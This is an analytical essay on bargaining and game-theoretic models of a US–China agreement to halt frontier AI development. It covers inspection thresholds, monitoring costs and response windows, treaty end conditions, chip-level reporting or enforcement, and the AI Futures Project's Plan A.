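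If arming is fully visible, there is no war. Suppose a training programme costs 0.5 and would raise a state's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.8. Next year, 5 units of the stake would then move from its rival to the state, worth 4.5 today. Sabotage would destroy the programme, and each side would lose 1. A rival that saw the programme would sabotage it, because losing 1 is better than losing 4.5. The state expects this, so it never starts the programme.

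Inspections don't have to be perfect to deter a secret programme. If the rival attacks only when it has evidence, starting one isn't worthwhile as long as inspectors would find it at least 73 percent of the time.

Now suppose inspectors would find a programme only half the time. If the rival waited for evidence, the state would always start a programme. The rival would therefore attack even when inspectors found nothing. But if the rival always attacked, the state would have no reason to spend money on a programme. In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. The state starts a programme 36 percent of the time, and when inspectors find nothing, the rival attacks anyway 71 percent of the time. In almost four-fifths of these attacks, there is no programme.

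Debs and Monteiro find that states are more likely to launch preventive attacks on countries that aren't arming when such attacks are more effective. In the example, if sabotage reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.5 instead of 1, almost nine-tenths of the attacks made without evidence hit a state that was keeping the treaty. Debs and Monteiro's historical case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

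Visibility prevents war in this model, but it doesn't always preserve a halt. If sabotage risked nuclear retaliation and so cost the rival more than 4.5, the rival would see the programme go ahead and do nothing, so the treaty would collapse without a war. Between the United States and China, inspections will therefore support a halt only if each side also has a response it would use, such as restarting its own programme. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions another response, in which each party holds keys to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop development there by withholding them. No such system exists yet, and Finke's analysis assumes that the parties won't have one.

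A treaty is also easier to enforce if cheating brings a smaller advantage. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, judge agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. If a secret programme could raise the cheating state's chance to 0.5 instead of 0.8, inspectors would need to catch it only 46 percent of the time.

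### What a halt leaves in place

Aarne and Petrie assume that a treaty would roughly preserve the current balance of power. Whether it would depends on what the treaty limits. If each country must stop at its current level, the leader keeps its advantage, and a follower that expects to catch up by racing may refuse the treaty. If the treaty sets one ceiling for everyone, the follower can catch up to that ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a common ceiling.

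A common ceiling on AI still shifts power toward the follower, but perhaps not by enough to break the treaty. If the follower's chance of winning rose from 0.3 to 0.5, a treaty could just survive, but only if the leader kept most of the benefits in the meantime.

Capability can also rise under a fixed ceiling, through better algorithms and training data. In Chadefaux's terms, knowledge is a source of power that a state can't hand over. But Chadefaux argues that knowledge is useful mainly when combined with material resources, so a state can compensate by giving up more of those resources.

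For AI, this would mean lowering the limit on computation over time. If algorithms improved enough each year to halve the computation needed for a given capability, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to halve every year to hold capability constant. After ten years it would be about 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of what Scher and colleagues would let anyone use without approval. Inspectors would then have to watch operations small enough to hide easily. That difficulty is a good argument for the draft's limits on research, although research is harder to inspect than chips.

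If chip production continues during the halt, both states could also train much larger models as soon as it ends. That prospect can undermine a treaty years before it expires. Suppose a ten-year treaty holds the rising state's chance of winning at 0.3, and everyone expects it to jump to 0.8 when the treaty expires. For the first five years, the declining state is willing to wait. Once five years remain, the two states' claims add up to slightly more than the stake, as they did when the shift took five years, so the declining state attacks halfway through the treaty.

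A treaty is easier for the declining state to accept when nobody knows when it will end. If the treaty has the same chance of ending every year, and the jump would follow without warning, the state can accept it as long as that chance is below about 15 percent.

The Washington Naval Treaty, one of Chadefaux's main examples, did end in a race. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, the limits lapsed two years later, and in 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in history. Its designers had started work well before the limits expired.

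### Ending a halt without a race

Finke examined eight earlier agreements, most of them on weapons or the environment, and found that none set out the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The agreements mostly regulate how a single state can leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, had no end date, but either side could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002.

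Finke compares seven conditions for raising or removing an AI agreement's cap on training computation. The main criterion is accuracy, meaning whether the condition tracks the real danger. The others are how easily the parties can verify that it has been met, how much freedom it leaves each state, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. None of these criteria directly measures whether the parties would race once the cap was raised. The table gives Finke's grades for accuracy and verifiability, and its last column applies the bargaining models.

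| What ends or loosens the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | Effect on a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, unless all parties agree | Medium | High | None while it lasts, but a state that wants to leave may cheat |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Everyone prepares for the same day |
| One state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | That state can prepare before it gives notice |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | A state can cause incidents to prolong the halt |
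| Progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Less danger, but winning becomes more attractive |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | No rival projects, if the parties can share control |
| Conditions to be agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | Depends on the conditions, and on who gains if talks fail |

Progress on safety is the most natural condition, and the only one Finke grades high for accuracy. The parties might ask a council of experts whether the danger has fallen far enough, or require a model that resists a set number of hours of attempts to make it produce harmful output. But safety research can make the power problem worse. A rising state has less to gain by breaking a treaty if it fears losing control of its AI. Once researchers remove that risk, the state has a strong reason to break the treaty and build quickly. The parties would therefore need protection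 against a power shift just when AI became safe to build.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed its members to research and led to binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Unlike the convention, Finke's agreement would impose limits from the start and leave only the conditions for raising them to be settled later.

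This is sensible given how little anyone knows about what would make AI safe. But an extension requires agreement, so a state that expects to win a race can refuse it. Racing is then the fallback in the renewal talks, and the state with the most chips gets the best terms. Both sides would have reason to spend the five years building data centres, unless the treaty also limited those.

Withdrawal rules involve a similar trade-off. Finke suggests four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. But a member that had quietly prepared could use the clause to restart before its partners were ready. Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. Their draft has no end date, and a state that wants to leave must wait 12 months and be certified as unable to build dangerous AI. That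 protects the remaining members, though a government might hesitate to sign a treaty it could leave only by giving up its ability to compete.

Two arrangements deal with the power shift more directly. One is to raise the cap in many small steps, as Finke envisages, and to continue inspections throughout. A treaty can survive even a large shift in power if the shift is slow enough, so gradual increases could let both states resume development without a race, provided no single step produced a sudden jump in capability. The parties could test new models after each step and stop raising the cap if a model did much better than expected.

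The other option is a joint project. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored project among their conditions for ending the halt. If it were the only project allowed to build more advanced AI, neither state could pull ahead by developing its own. Finke warns that the project could become more powerful than any of its members, and that a state whose participation was essential could block it to keep the halt in force. The members would also have to agree on who controls the project's AI, which could be as hard as agreeing on who wins the race.

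Chadefaux's account of the European Coal and Steel Community is somewhat encouraging. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put the industries they would need for a war under a common High Authority. It could fine members that broke the rules but couldn't physically stop them. It improved security mainly by providing early warning, and it let German industry grow without alarming France. But France and West Germany also depended on the United States for their defence, and no stronger power could reassure the United States and China in the same way.

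## How long can monitoring keep a halt agreement stable?

In the main example of Gan's model, monitoring can sustain a halt agreement for about a year and a half. After that, a secret programme could catch up so fast that the agreement would no longer be worth what it takes to deter it. This figure isn't a forecast, because it depends on payoffs chosen without evidence. But whatever the exact payoffs, if countries keep adding computing power during a halt, each has less and less time to respond to a breakout by the other.

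### The four payoffs

Each of the two countries chooses either to pause AI development or to advance it secretly. Survival is worth 1 to each, and complete control over advanced AI is worth another 4. They share control equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

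| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause. Monitoring can change this. The game then runs as follows:

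1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each country pauses or secretly advances, without knowing what the other has chosen.
4. If only one advances, inspectors may find out before its breakout becomes decisive.
5. The other country then either restarts its own programme, which leads to a race, or keeps waiting.

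Discovery deters a breakout only if the honest country would restart in response. Here it would, because it values a race at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6. The same test determined whether a threat to race was credible in Nash's model. If a race is so dangerous that the honest country prefers to wait, no amount of monitoring will deter its rival.

### How much monitoring is enough?

Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout, in findings per month, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−*mw*). A cheating country gets 3.2 if they miss it and 1.0 if they don't, so complying is at least as good as cheating when

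3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

A successful breakout gains a country 0.7, while getting caught loses it 1.5. To deter a breakout, the chance that inspectors fail to find it in time, e^(−*mw*), can be at most 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, so *mw* must be at least 0.383. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout and would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it in time, which is enough to deter because the loss from getting caught is more than twice the gain from success.

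There is also an upper limit on the *m* that the countries will accept. An agreement gives each of them 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more than a race, but monitoring takes away 27*m*, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/*w* is at most 0.056, so the window must be at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

A defence ministry might not be satisfied with a 32 percent chance of detection. The calculation assumes that the rival weighs its payoffs correctly. If the rival attempted a breakout anyway, it would probably succeed. Catching 90 percent of breakouts within 12 months would require an *m* of 0.19 and cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. Spending the whole gain on monitoring would catch only about half of breakouts in that time.

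### Why the window shrinks

If the follower breaks out, the response window is the time it needs to catch up with the halted leader minus the time the leader needs to restart. In the main example, the leader can restart at once, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause.

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, so the gap stays the same. But both keep building data centres. Computing power doubles every six months, but because returns diminish, the speed of research doubles only every year. A follower that breaks out in the second year starts from the same capability as before, but does research much faster.

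| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement can hold until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would reduce each country's payoff to 0.70, less than the country would get by racing.

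Inspectors could miss this power shift if they looked only at AI models. A fixed standard for detection can also become too weak. Detecting a breakout within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a follower that broke out at month 12 would overtake the leader in less than ten months.

The most direct remedy is to limit computing power too. If computing power stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking, at least until better algorithms began to shrink it again. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the last date would come earlier, at month 10.9.

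### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Agreement can't start |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Copying supplies 61 percent of the follower's initial progress, not 81 | 8.0 |
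| Copying supplies 41 percent | 2.5 |
| Copying supplies none | Agreement can't start |

With cheaper monitoring, the limit is 31.8 months because the planned pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed.

In the last three rows, the follower is still six months behind but relies more on its own research, which shortens its catch-up time. With as much computing power as the leader and no copying, it would catch up in only 4.4 months. An agreement could still start between two such countries if monitoring cost half as much, because the critical window would then be 3.45 months.

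In the main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to using 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. McGuire estimated that China would produce a similar share this year, about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms, but Chinese firms also import chips and rent others abroad.

When two countries have equal capability, a breakout puts the cheating country ahead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a country needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if it needs only six months, the agreement can't start.

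Safety research helps by making the pause less dangerous. In Gan's simulations, if the follower matched the leader's safety research throughout a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe would fall by about a third, from 2.3 percent to 1.6. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10 percent risk raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes a breakout less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring.

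But this assumes that the research makes only the pause safer. Researchers would still know what they had learned if the agreement collapsed. If the same research also cut the risks of a breakout and a race by a third, the critical window would rise to 12.6 months and no agreement could start. Such research would still save lives if a race followed, but it could make the race more likely.

### Can a weaker leader make the agreement last longer?

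So far, we have assumed that the two countries expect equal control after a race. If the leader expects 55 percent of control, the agreement's last date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If it expects 45 percent, the last date moves to month 25.7.

A weaker fallback therefore seems to have an advantage that didn't appear in the models of dividing the gains, since the agreement could last longer. But the leader would get less from it. At 45 percent, a race is worth 0.88 to the leader instead of 1.0, and 1.12 to the follower. By Nash's formula, the leader would then get 2.38 of the 5 units from a joint pause instead of 2.5.

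A pause in Gan's game preserves each side's share of control, so the follower gets better terms from a pause when the leader's share is smaller. When the leader's share falls to 45 percent, the follower's payoff from cooperating rises from 2.5 to 2.68, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The follower therefore has less to gain by cheating, and its critical window drops to 5.4 months.

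To see how much the terms matter, we can recalculate the dates for a treaty that gives each country 2.5 regardless of who would do better in a race.

| Leader's share of control after a race | Last month if the terms follow that share | Last month if each country gets 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10.8 | About 18 |
| 50% | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| 45% | 25.7 | About 14 |

With equal terms, a weaker leader makes the agreement shorter, because the follower has less to fear from a race. The agreement in Gan's example therefore lasts longer because the leader accepts worse terms. A strong leader can benefit from accepting worse terms too. At 55 percent, giving up 0.18 of its payoff would extend the agreement by about seven months. The game doesn't allow such payments, but real negotiators could offer trade concessions or pay more of the cost of monitoring.

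The result also assumes that there are always 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. That window should shrink during the pause as the leader's computing power grows. If a breakout by the leader becomes decisive after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, monitoring can keep an agreement with equal shares stable until month 12.4. Lowering the leader's share to 45 percent shortens this to about month 7, because the leader becomes the country with more reason to cheat.

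Halting first is still not a good way to get a durable treaty, because the ground that the follower gains before the treaty also shortens the response window. In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. If the treaty took six months to negotiate, the follower would need only six more, which is less than the critical window of 6.89 months. For the treaty to last, the leader would have to reach an agreement within about five months of halting, or within six and a half if its share of control had fallen to 45 percent and the terms reflected this.

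### How far can we trust these dates?

The dates change a lot if the payoffs reflect the risks in Gan's simulations, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a 36-month joint pause has a 2.3 percent chance. At those risks, the leader's threat to restart isn't credible at first, so monitoring can't deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can hold from then until month 10.4, but something other than monitoring would have to sustain it for the first six months.

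A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily make an agreement last longer. If full-speed development by one country has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the threat is credible from the start. But the agreement is also worth less, so the countries stop paying for enough monitoring almost immediately. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement only to month 5.3.

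The game also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. This may be too pessimistic. In the same model, a leader that waited 36 months could still finish first, so the follower's breakout wouldn't be decisive if only the finish mattered.

Even when monitoring is good enough to make a stable halt agreement possible, racing remains an equilibrium, because each government does better by cheating if it expects the other to cheat. For the agreement to last, the governments must also expect each other to keep it.

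Gan solves the game for one review date at a time and doesn't model repeated renewals. The prospect of further cooperation might make both sides more patient, as in the simple treaty example. Inspectors in the game also never raise a false alarm. In practice, a mistaken report could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

### When inspections are dangerous

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the harm to the inspected state's security matters more. Inspectors who visit a military base to check for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, and a rival could use that information.

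In one model, one state might arm and the other might respond with force or with an arms buildup of its own. The state that might arm can open itself to inspections or stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites. A deal requires inspections that catch cheating often enough to deter it, but don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both requirements, there is no deal.

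Coe and Vaynman find that without this danger, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to arm. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats does no better than if it had armed openly without a deal, and both sides save the cost of arming by cooperating. This result depends on monitoring costing almost no money, whereas Gan assumes the opposite. For AI, inspectors and chip registers should be cheap compared with the data centres they monitor, so money may well be the smaller obstacle.

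The danger that a country will exploit inspections could still end an agreement early. In an invented extension of Gan's game, suppose that exploiting inspections is worth 1.0 when there is no monitoring, and 0.3 more for every additional 0.01 findings per month. Once monitoring passes 0.05 findings per month, exploiting inspections is worth more than the 2.5 from cooperating. From about month 16, deterring a breakout requires monitoring above 0.05, so the agreement would fail then, even if both countries could still afford the inspectors.

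Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms competitions that account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries.

- **Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.** Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but inspectors never saw enough to reassure other countries.
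- **The great powers between the world wars.** Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to make sure that Germany stayed weaker. Limits on large warships were easier to agree on because spies could count the ships.
- **The Cold War.** Most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. In the few cases where inspections seemed relatively safe, as in the later negotiations on the INF Treaty, the two sides accepted them.

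These cases show that governments do turn down deals for this reason. They are less useful for judging how often the danger was decisive, because all three also involved deep hostility and many other disputes.

Frontier data centres are large and often privately owned, so inspectors could visit them without entering a military base. But the same chips may run military or intelligence systems, and harmful software is harder to tell from harmless software than a warship is from a civilian ship. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be more dangerous for a secretive state, because outsiders know less about it beforehand. The same inspection would probably be riskier for China than for the United States, so equal inspection rights could favour the United States.

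### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Some of this danger might be avoidable if inspectors could verify a narrow fact about how chips were used without learning anything else. Aarne and Petrie propose adding a secure processor to each AI chip, which could prove how the chip had been used or block certain uses. A data centre could then show, without disclosing its other work, that it hadn't trained a forbidden model. Each government would need to trust the processors, which could contain a hidden weakness. One solution is for each side to design a processor and for both processors to control every chip.

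These chips could support two kinds of agreement. In the first, the chips only report violations, and other states respond by leaving the agreement. In the second, the chips block violations, and changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from most or all of the parties.

Enforcement sounds safer, but Aarne and Petrie think that reporting would usually be more stable. Their measure is again the cheater's chance of winning the race that follows. If an equal treaty is worth 1 and losing the race is worth 0, a state complies as long as

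(value of winning) × (chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (cheater's chance of winning) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a state complies unless its chance of winning by cheating is above 74 percent. If chips only report violations, its rival can resume as soon as it learns of the cheating, so the cheater's chance of winning may stay close to 50 percent. If chips enforce the rules, a state that finds a way around them may gain a long head start while its rival's chips remain locked. If that raises its chance of winning to 90 percent, cheating is worth 1.2, compared with 1 for complying, and the agreement fails.

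Gan's game supports this concern, because a leader that needs just two months to restart loses eight months of the agreement. Any system that locks chips would need to let honest states unlock theirs quickly without making it easy for dishonest states to do the same.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the formula treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold would fall from 74 percent to 68 percent, making cheating somewhat more tempting. A high chance of winning could also keep the leader from joining the treaty. If the leader had an 80 percent chance of winning, racing would be worth 1.08 to it, and the follower would have to offer slightly better than equal terms.

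Enforcement does have an advantage over monitoring if an agreement breaks down. Chips that only report can go straight back to unrestricted use, and after a long halt there could be a huge number of them. The resulting race might be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement prevented. Enforcement would also be better if a few hours of cheating could give a state a decisive advantage, though Aarne and Petrie consider this unlikely.

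### Could a pause last five years?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan uses, has proposed a much longer pause. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July, sets out Plan A, the group's recommendation for governments. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. In the meantime they use the AI they have to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

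Five years is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example, but the two pauses aren't directly comparable. The pause in Gan's model begins when AI can automate the engineering work behind new AI models, well before AI reaches the level at which Plan A stops.

Plan A also relies on keeping a secret programme small. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, the two governments would control the supply of new chips, locate about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move these to data centres that both sides could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that a programme using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

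That is much longer than the 12 months a follower needs in Gan's model, partly because that follower can use its whole programme and only has to overtake a halted leader. Under Plan A, a country that wanted to use its whole programme would have to take over audited data centres, and its rival would notice. The plan would therefore mostly solve the problem of detecting a violation and leave the problem of how to respond to one. But Astral Codex Ten expects even this system to weaken as technology improves, because chip tracking will no longer work once a few scattered computers are enough to train dangerous AI.

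The plan is less convincing on how countries would respond to a violation. Each country could destroy the other's computing power if it was willing to lose its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that the plan has no rules for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while in use, American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree.

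Another objection in the critique is that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. One of the plan's creators replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the current situation, and invited better proposals. That is a reasonable defence of trying, but it doesn't address the main weakness. A government is unlikely to destroy much of its own economy over ambiguous evidence, and its rival will know this. A milder response, such as restarting its own programme, is more credible, but only while there is still time for it to work.
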